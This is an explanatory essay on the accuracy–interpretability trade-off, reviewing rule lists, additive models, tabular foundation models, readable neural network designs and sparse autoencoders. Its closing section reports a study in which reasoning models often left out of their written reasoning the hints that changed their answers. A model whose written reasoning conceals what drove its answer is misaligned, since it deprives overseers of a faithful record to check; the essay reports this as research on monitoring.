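If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, an organisation can use the readable one and has no black box to explain. Many researchers think this is seldom possible, because they expect models to gain accuracy as they become harder to read. Evidence for this trade-off was thin for years, but it became stronger in 2026, when the best black boxes for tabular data pulled well ahead of the best readable models on a standard benchmark.

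### The DARPA chart

The best-known chart of the trade-off appeared in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It shows learning methods becoming less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not drawn from data and that its axes have no units. Anyone redrawing it from real results would have to choose which methods to compare, and it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

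Rudin claims that the accuracy gap is usually small for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of late payments. Once the data is prepared, logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as neural networks and random forests. Changing the settings of one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. For raw pixels or sound, the choice of algorithm has a large effect, and Rudin does not claim that the gap is small.

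Many papers still report large differences in accuracy, which Rudin attributes to the way researchers publish. Reviewers often reject papers that show little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to pick favourable datasets and to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

A 2018 credit-scoring contest gave some support to this view. The company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. Rudin, who worked on one of the entries, reports that the readable models performed as well as the black boxes and that her entry, an additive model, won a prize.

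*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still matter. If a complex model avoids 1,000 of the mistakes that a crude guess would make, a simple model with 90 per cent of its power still makes 100 of them.

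### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models. For any dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film whose witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Jabbar Zare and colleagues write the definition as

R = { h in H : error(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × error(h*) }

H is the family of models under consideration, h* is the most accurate of them, and ε is the extra error that people will tolerate, as a fraction of h*'s error. If h* is wrong in 30 per cent of cases and ε is 0.05, the set contains every model in H that is wrong in at most 31.5 per cent.

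The argument starts from the fact that a dataset is finite, so many models that work differently may fit it almost equally well. Rudin suspects this is common, because random forests, neural networks and other methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data. If the set of such models is large and varied, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, which may also be accurate enough to belong to the set.

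Rudin presents this as a hypothesis, and it can fail. A large set might contain only complicated models. The set may also be tiny if the outcome follows an intricate rule with little randomness. For example, a lamp might be wired to ten switches so that it lights up whenever an odd number are on. The best model makes no mistakes, so under the formula only perfect models qualify. A weighted sum of the switches does no better than guessing, and a decision tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. A person can state the rule in one sentence, but only by counting switches, and neither kind of model can express such a rule compactly.

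Rearrest is much harder to predict than the lamp because it depends on events after release that no record contains. Even the best model makes many mistakes, and a crude rule may do almost as well. The argument is therefore most convincing for tasks that nobody can do very well.

Membership also depends on the best model available. If the best black box has an error of 20 per cent and ε is 0.05, the limit is 21 per cent, so a readable model with an error of 20.8 per cent qualifies. If a new black box cuts the best error to 18 per cent, the limit falls to 18.9 per cent and the readable model no longer qualifies, although its own error has not changed.

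Two equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same people. If each is wrong about 300 people in 1,000, and none of those people are the same, the models give different results for 600. An organisation that replaces its black box with an equally accurate rule list may therefore change many individual decisions.

Simple models have a further advantage, which Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, express as a bound on the error a model will make on new cases:

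true error ≤ training error + √( (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

|F| is the number of models the algorithm could have chosen, n is the number of training cases, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With 7,000 cases and δ at 0.05, an algorithm choosing among a million models should have a true error no more than 3.5 percentage points above its training error. For a family of 10¹⁰⁰ models the allowance is 12.9 points. This is a worst case, and large models often do far better on new data than such a bound guarantees. It also gives no assurance that a small family contains an accurate model in the first place.

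In practice, researchers have to try building a readable model to find out whether an accurate one exists. Jabbar Zare and colleagues note that researchers can list the whole Rashomon set (all the models in a family that are nearly as accurate as the best one) only for fairly simple families, such as rule lists and decision trees.

### CORELS and COMPAS

Rudin's most famous example compares COMPAS with the three-rule list that CORELS learned from the Broward County records. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on those records, but does not give the rates. On this evidence, a court in Broward County would lose little accuracy by using the free list instead of COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 inputs.

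The comparison is much weaker evidence about readable models in general. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin herself says it is probably not very complicated, so a simple published model matching its accuracy does not show how much accuracy an organisation loses by avoiding complex models.

CORELS also had an advantage because it was trained on defendants from Broward County, where the two tools were compared, while experts designed COMPAS for use across the country. The error Barenstein found in ProPublica's two-year file, the usual source for these records, may have added to that advantage, because a model trained on the file learns its inflated rearrest rate, and COMPAS was not trained on it. The tie may also mean only that neither tool is very good, since rearrest is hard to predict.

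Broader comparisons avoid some of these problems. Rudin cites two recidivism studies, one of which she co-wrote, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones were about equally accurate for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

### Additive models against boosted trees

Additive models are a stronger test of the trade-off than short rule lists because each of their curves can take almost any shape. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes them as very powerful, especially when the curves are built from small boosted trees, as in an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Kruschel and colleagues tested the trade-off by comparing modern additive models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call the results strong evidence against the trade-off, but note that the study covered few datasets and left out other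 kinds of readable model.

A large medical comparison also found little difference in accuracy between transparent and black-box models. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten types of model on US health survey answers from 442,067 people to identify those who had already had a heart attack. The EBM reached an AUC of 0.8430. CatBoost, a black box that adds up decision trees without limiting the features in each, reached 0.8439, and plain logistic regression reached 0.8405.

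The choice of features affected performance far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of the same survey had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their models used two answers that often result from heart disease being found: whether the person had a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and whether they had had a chest scan. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed those two features, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, more than fifty times the difference between the EBM and CatBoost.

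One survey cannot show whether transparent models are less accurate on other data. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared many methods on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training cases per dataset. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a new kind of black box.

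| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The EBM almost matches CatBoost on two of the collections and trails it by one or two points on the others. Logistic regression trails CatBoost by 4 to 9 points, which is evidence against the claim that such simple models usually do as well. Rudin could fairly reply that the claim concerns data that an analyst has carefully prepared, and that benchmarks rarely allow for such preparation. But in that case, the results on most of these datasets don't test the claim.

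The EBM's disadvantage is larger when it predicts quantities instead of categories. On 119 datasets, its typical error was 0.60 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2.

### Choosing among readable models

If one readable model performs poorly, others may still perform well. Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of readable methods so far, testing nine regression methods on 137 real datasets and seven yes-or-no classification methods on 79. They included no black-box models, so their results do not measure the trade-off between readability and accuracy, but they help to show how thoroughly an organisation has to search before concluding that no readable model is good enough.

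In regression, EBMs ranked highest alongside symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. Dataset characteristics such as the number of cases and the shape of the relationships helped to predict which method would do best. In classification, no ranking was stable, and the same characteristics gave almost no guidance. A lender predicting default therefore has to try several readable methods before deciding that it needs a black box. Rudin's milder proposal would make companies report the accuracy of readable alternatives, but a company could comply by testing one weak alternative unless the rule required more.

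### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, a black box for a table of loans learned only from that table. A tabular foundation model is a large network that its makers train beforehand on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they built theirs:

1. Generate an artificial table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, and pick one column as the outcome.
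2. Show the model some rows with their outcomes, and train it to predict the outcomes of the other rows.
3. Repeat with new tables, so that the model learns how to predict from tables in general.

A bank then gives the network its past loans, with their outcomes, and a new application. The network processes them together and returns a prediction without further training. Its predictions are harder to interpret than an ordinary network's because each one depends on the past loans as well as the network's weights.

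TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, launched as a continuously updated benchmark, tracks how such models compare with others. They examined 1,053 datasets that earlier studies had used and kept 51. The ranking uses Elo scores, as in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and the chance that one method beats another on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

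where d is its lead in points. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 per cent. The scores below come from the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues printed in autumn 2026, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Model | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 18% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 1,246 | 49% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | – |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,400 | 70% |
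| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 89% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 97% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% |

The gap has widened quickly. *TabPFN-3* (2026), which appeared in May, led the EBM by about 370 points, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), which appeared in September, led it by about 600. Kumo-Tabular leads it by about 700 points, and by more than 1,200 on the 13 regression datasets alone.

TabPFN-v2's score makes the change since 2025 look larger than it was. The model cannot handle more than 10,000 training cases, and the full leaderboard fills in substitute results for datasets a model cannot run on. Erickson and colleagues found that TabPFN-v2 already led by a wide margin on the smaller datasets it could handle. The EBM's score is for a weighted average of several tuned EBMs, which is harder to interpret than a single EBM. With default settings, the EBM scored 1,192.

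Elo also counts wins without regard to their size, so a model that was slightly better on every dataset would have an enormous lead. The leaderboard's "improvability" figure is more useful here, because it gives the percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. It is 20.6 per cent for the tuned EBM, 16.7 for CatBoost and 4.4 for Kumo-Tabular. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, it is 0.10 short of a perfect score, and cutting that shortfall by a fifth would raise the AUC to 0.92. That gap is not negligible, though it varies a lot between datasets.

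On the heart-attack survey, an earlier foundation model called TabICL beat the EBM's AUC by only 0.001. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did not test the leading models of 2026, which might do better. But ten very different methods finished within half an AUC point of one another, so the survey answers probably contain little more information that any model could use. The Rashomon argument works best when the outcome is noisy, as it is here.

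Some researchers use foundation models to build more readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Eisenberg and colleagues fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find the 400 most similar training cases and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models' outputs.

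This method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 tests. A loan applicant could see how much each feature added to the score. But the weights do not show why the foundation model selected those 400 cases, and Eisenberg and colleagues warn that even a feature with a weight of zero may have influenced the prediction through that selection. The method is therefore a grey-box model, because its opaque part still affects every decision.

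### Time, expertise and trade secrets

Readable models take more time and expertise to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for the smallest model take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". Rudin agrees that the constraints that keep a model readable make the optimisation harder, and adds that somebody who knows the field must decide which constraints make sense. Many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

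However, a transparent model can be much faster to run. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues timed predictions for 88,413 people, the EBM took a tenth of a second and TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. A hospital scoring one patient at a time would not notice the difference, but a health service that repeatedly scores a whole population might.

Transparency has a separate drawback for the seller, who loses trade secrets. A company that charges for each prediction has little left to sell once customers can work out the score on paper. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and publishing the model. She admits that applying a ban on black boxes too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

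Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who tries to raise their credit score becomes a better borrower. This works for a feature like paying bills on time, but less well for one that is only correlated with creditworthiness, because an applicant could change it without becoming more likely to repay.

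### When reading a model improves the data

Benchmarks hold the data fixed, but analysts usually clean it, train a model, look at the results and clean it again. Rudin argues that a readable model can end up more accurate because it helps with this process. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. When the team compared algorithms on a fixed version of the data, their performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse.

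Erickson and colleagues list the lack of such work on features as a limitation that could change TabArena's ranking, though by how much is unknown. The New York project is one team's account of its own work, with no second team that put the same effort into the data while using a black box. An organisation could also use a simple model to find the faults in its data and then train a black box on the corrected data. The project therefore supports building a readable model during development more than it supports using one to make the final decisions.

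Correcting the data can also lower the measured accuracy, as it did with the heart-attack survey, where the higher figure was spurious. Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified the two suspect features by asking what each feature meant before they trained any models.

### Whether one or two AUC points matter

Selbæk and Hammer's additive models scored 1.7 AUC points lower than their black boxes. Gaps of that size are common, so organisations need a way to judge them. A model with an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.84 correctly ranks about two more of every 100 random pairs of a positive and a negative case. Organisations don't make decisions about random pairs, so this difference does little to show whether the gap matters in practice.

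The gap may not be real. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues repeated their training on five random splits of the data, the EBM's AUC varied by about 0.002, twice the gap between it and TabICL. They had decided before seeing the results to treat any gap below 0.005 as unimportant. Setting the margin in advance prevents people from choosing one that suits the model they prefer, but a margin in AUC is still somewhat arbitrary.

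It is better to compare the models at the threshold where people will use them. Net benefit does this by subtracting false alarms from correct detections, with a weight for how much each false alarm matters:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people, and p is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. If p is 5 per cent, 19 false positives cancel out one true positive.

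Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, about 570 of whom have had a heart attack. The readable model finds 485 of them and raises 3,020 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.0326. A black box finds the same 485 with 2,925 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.0331. Avoiding those 95 false alarms is worth as much as finding five more cases. The clinic can weigh this improvement against the benefit of being able to read the model.

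Differences between groups may be much larger than the difference between models. With a single threshold, the EBM in the heart study detected 89.0 per cent of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4 per cent of women's, and a boosted-tree black box had almost the same gap. Deleting the EBM's terms for sex still left a gap of about four points. Editing its curves and baselines reduced the gap to about one point, and using separate thresholds for men and women did the same for the black box. The EBM's advantage was that readers could see how sex affected the score through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

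A small gain in accuracy can save a large lender a lot of money. If a better model reduces defaults from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent of 100,000 loans, and each default costs $5,000, the lender saves $1 million. The cost of hidden faults in a black-box model is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what those faults are. The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project could not tell what dangerous patterns their neural network had learned, so they gave up some accuracy to use a model they could check.

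## Neural networks designed to be readable

Rule lists and additive models need features that already mean something, such as age or heart rate. They do poorly on photographs and prose, because a single pixel or word reveals little about the answer. For these tasks, people can build an accurate transparent model only if they can make neural networks readable. Several designs are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but a large part of each remains opaque. The design that people can follow in most detail works only in very small models.

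### The computation-path test

Gao, Meng and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. But a design can pass this test even if those parts have very little effect on the output, or if there are too many of them for anyone to read.

Suppose a network for knee X-rays has one named concept and a side channel that carries an unnamed number u:

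score = 0.01 × (bone spurs) + 5 × u

Changing the entry for bone spurs from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.01, so the design passes even though u determines the output in almost every case. An assessor therefore also has to check how much of the output depends on the named parts.

A network with a billion named parts would pass too, as long as each part had a clear description and a real effect on the output. Reading one description per second without a break would take almost 32 years. Software could pick out the few parts that mattered most for one output, but the assessor would then be reading only a selection, as with Caruana's six-term summaries of a model with thousands of terms.

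### Image networks that compare parts

Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced the best-known readable image network in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird in four steps:

1. Ordinary network layers turn the photograph into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with a set of prototypes, which are cells from training photographs.
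3. For each prototype, it keeps the closest match and converts the distance d into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

The conversion in the third step is

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite. With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. A user sees the matching patches side by side, such as this bird's head and a sparrow's head from the training set, and the points the match contributed. The prototypes are part of the computation, since deleting one removes its points from the total.

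On a standard collection of images of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. Checking the whole model would mean looking at its 2,000 prototype patches, which is tedious but possible.

The main criticism is that "looks like" here means a small distance between the network's internal numbers, and two patches can be close in those numbers for reasons no viewer would guess. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes too small to see in a photograph could make a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's belly. Compressing a photograph as a JPEG also changed the similarity scores, although people could hardly tell the two versions apart. Each cell of the grid depends on pixels well outside the patch the user sees.

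The first of these failures needs an attacker, but the second could easily happen by accident. If two hospitals compress their X-rays differently, a prototype might respond to the compression instead of the disease, and the patches on the screen would look just as convincing.

The final sum in ProtoPNet is as easy to read as a scoring system, but the similarities that go into it are not. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, in which they change the colour, shape or texture of an image and measure how much each change affects the similarity score. This can show, for example, that a prototype responds to a bird's colour more than its shape. However, the method is a post-hoc explanation, which Rudin and ProtoPNet's other designers built the model to make unnecessary.

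### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele took a different approach in 2022 by changing the basic arithmetic of a network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit computes

output = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ × sign of cos(x, w)

where x is the list of inputs, ‖x‖ is its length, and w is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1. The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they are unrelated. With B set to 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B set to 2, a cosine of 0.5 produces a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights closely resemble the pattern in the image, and training pushes them in that direction.

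For any one image, each unit in effect multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, so the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, which software can display as a picture. Unlike most saliency maps, this picture accounts for the output exactly. The designers reported accuracy similar to ordinary networks' on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that researchers have since adapted trained language models in the same way.

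But the weighted sum differs for every image, which limits what people can learn from it. For example, a unit might have B = 2, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The inputs have length 5 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The explanation attributes all of this to the first input because the second has a weight of 0. Yet if the second input falls to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises to 3, so the second input was lowering the output. A B-cos picture can therefore break down one result correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed it.

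### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A concept bottleneck forces a network to pass its information through named quantities. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such bottlenecks into language models, first to classify text and then to generate it.

To sort texts into categories, the researchers asked ChatGPT to list concepts that suggest each category, such as "overpriced" for a negative restaurant review. This gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A second program scored how well each training text matched each concept, and the researchers trained the bottleneck to reproduce those scores. A short weighted sum of the concepts then determines the category. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

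| Dataset | Black box | Concept model | Concept model without corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8 | 98.1 | 93.1 |
| AGnews (news topics) | 95.1 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia topics) | 99.2 | 99.3 | 98.3 |

The concept model matches the black box only after a step that corrects the concept labels. This step sets a concept's training score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different category from the one ChatGPT wrote the concept for. For example, if a reviewer writes that a restaurant was expensive but worth it and gives it a good rating, the model is trained to score that review zero for "overpriced". The concept scores therefore partly reflect the category the model is supposed to predict from them, which is a form of leakage that comes from the labels.

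When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from their model, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. They used another language model to check these reviews and found that 79 per cent clearly complained about prices. In the other 564, "overpriced" had apparently represented something else.

Writing text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added an unnamed layer (a side channel) alongside the concepts. To keep this layer from duplicating the concepts, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the layer, while training the layer to prevent that detection. This made the concepts much more effective as controls. When the researchers increased the strength of the concept for one of DBpedia's 14 topics, the model wrote about that topic 76 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent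 without the extra training.

The only concepts in these writing experiments were the datasets' own categories, and the news data has just four. Four concepts might explain why an article is about sport, but the unnamed layer has to supply nearly everything else, including the grammar and the facts. Fluency also suffered on three of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is lower when the text is easier for another language model to predict. On Yelp, perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model and 6.6 for the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues consider differences of this size unimportant, because broken sentences can have a perplexity of around 500.

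### Transformers with few connections

A concept bottleneck makes only one layer of a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole network readable by removing most of its connections. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally connect each unit to thousands of others, and one unit may respond to many unrelated things. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left.

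They then looked for circuits, the sets of units and connections that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still did it well. They removed a unit by fixing its value at its average, so that it no longer carried information about the particular input. At the same overall quality of prediction, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

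The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit near the start of the network detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model then writes the matching mark. Freezing everything outside the circuits barely affected performance on the tasks, while removing the circuits made it much worse, so the model does use these circuits to perform the tasks.

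Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far and compares the average with a cut-off. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore fail on long lists. If the cut-off is 0.15, for example, two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. Among 40 symbols, the average is only 0.05, so the model wrongly writes one. When they tested this prediction, the model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

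This is some of the best evidence that reading a neural network can reveal where it goes wrong, because the researchers found a fault by studying the mechanism before they saw the model make the mistake. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they picked those three because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would have been hard to find without a task to guide the search.

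Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, which was not true of the ordinary models tested. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable but does not make them more efficient.

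### Guide Labs' language model

The startup Guide Labs has made the most ambitious attempt at a readable language model of useful size. In February 2026 it released a model with about 8 billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), any word the model produces can be traced to the input, to human concepts and to training data. In June the company launched Clarity, a platform that runs on a version of the model trained to follow instructions. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes the platform as a research preview available by invitation.

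The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), sets stricter conditions than the computation-path test. An explanation must also correctly predict what will happen when someone changes a concept, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Each concept's description must match what the concept encodes. The named concepts must account for a stated share of the output, and the model must report the rest separately.

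Steerling-8B has a layer of more than 33,000 concepts just before its output. To create them, the company had software tag millions of documents, merged the tags into a single list and trained another model to label more than a trillion words and word fragments. The score for each possible next word is then an exact sum:

score = Σ (contribution of each concept) + residual

The residual is the part of a score that belongs to no concept. Suppose the word "ambulance" gets a score of 6.0, made up of 2.0 from a concept for heart symptoms, 0.5 from one for urgency and a residual of 3.5. The user learns that heart symptoms contributed to the score, but that more than half of it came from no concept. Without seeing the residual, the user could mistake the two concepts for the whole explanation.

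To find out which input words mattered, the software hides a word and measures how much the score changes. An ordinary model may never have been trained on text with missing words, so the change in its score can be misleading. Steerling-8B learned to write by filling in hidden words, so a hidden word is normal input for it. The link to training data is weaker. The software finds passages that the model represents in a similar way, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

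The company that sells the technology compared models with and without the concept layer at many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with size. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the residual. In a second comparison by the company, Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of the averages for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison because it cannot separate the effect of the readable design from the effect of less training. The measures of readability are also the company's own.

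Most of the model is still a black box. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer decides which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. They also accept that concepts can leak, for example if "sports" also encodes a person's gender. The contribution calculated for "sports" would then be numerically correct, but its label would be incomplete.

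In an independent test, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability without actionability*) gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a danger such as a severe allergic reaction. They then tried to fix the model's mistakes by adjusting the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of danger. Among the cases that physicians had written for the study, the best simple setting corrected 17 of 85 missed dangers but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the relevant concepts worked no better than random ones.

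Basu and colleagues suggest that the concepts hardly affect the output, since 99.92 per cent of the concept values were close to zero. But with 33,732 concepts, that leaves about 27 active at a time, which may be plenty for a short message about one patient. A better explanation may be that the model had little medical judgement for the concepts to control. It flagged 35 per cent of the dangerous cases and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. The test also took place before the company launched Clarity with the instruction-trained version. The test still shows that a hospital should not assume it can correct a model just because the model has labelled controls.

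### Studying an ordinary network from the inside

Researchers can also leave the network alone and study it after training. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers in a more readable form:

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + e

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the language model. Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder has learned, and fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. The reconstruction error e is the part of h that the patterns don't reproduce. Training keeps e small and most of the fᵢ at zero, so that each text activates only a few patterns. Researchers work out what a pattern stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In one of Anthropic's Claude models, they found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge.

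A sparse autoencoder gives a post-hoc explanation, but unlike LIME it describes numbers that the network uses internally. Researchers can test a description by changing fᵢ, putting the altered numbers back into the network and checking whether the output changes. When turning up the pattern for the bridge makes the model write about the bridge, that is good evidence that the pattern affects what the model does. Gao, Meng and colleagues agree that such interventions make explanations more faithful, but point out that many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

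The reconstruction error e is a serious gap, because the network still uses e, although no pattern describes it. Even a small error can matter. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing what is common, so learning a pattern that occurs in one text in a million barely reduces its training error. The information an assessor needs to detect a rare and dangerous behaviour could therefore all be in e. One way to measure how much information is lost is to replace h with its reconstruction and let the model continue. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

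The patterns depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different patterns, and that some autoencoders with randomly set parts score as well on standard tests as fully trained ones. An assessor who finds no pattern for race therefore cannot conclude that the model ignores race.

Finding information inside a network also does not show that the network uses it. Basu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model, and it separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The model's own answers identified only 45 per cent of the dangers. They conclude that the model contains far more information than its answers show.

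That conclusion is probably too strong. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also report that a better method of reading the model's answers raises its detection rate to 73 per cent. The remaining gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

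Their attempts to correct Qwen had mixed results. They found 3,695 autoencoder patterns associated with danger, but turning up the top 20 changed no answers. Their autoencoder was small and not very sparse, with 1,455 patterns active at a time, so this result is weak evidence about better ones. Pushing Qwen's internal numbers directly towards those of correctly flagged cases worked better. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers but made four of 65 correct answers wrong.

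Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. This method could let people use a readable model to understand an efficient one, but so far it has worked only on very small networks and simple tasks.

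### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Because anyone can read these steps, such a model can look like a grey box with a readable part in plain English.

Written reasoning partly passes the computation-path test, because the model takes in its own earlier words when it chooses the next one, so editing the reasoning can change the answer. But the model also does much computation that it never writes down. Written reasoning is therefore like a concept bottleneck with a large side channel, and the model may use words differently from how a reader understands them.

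Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how much a model's written reasoning leaves out. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

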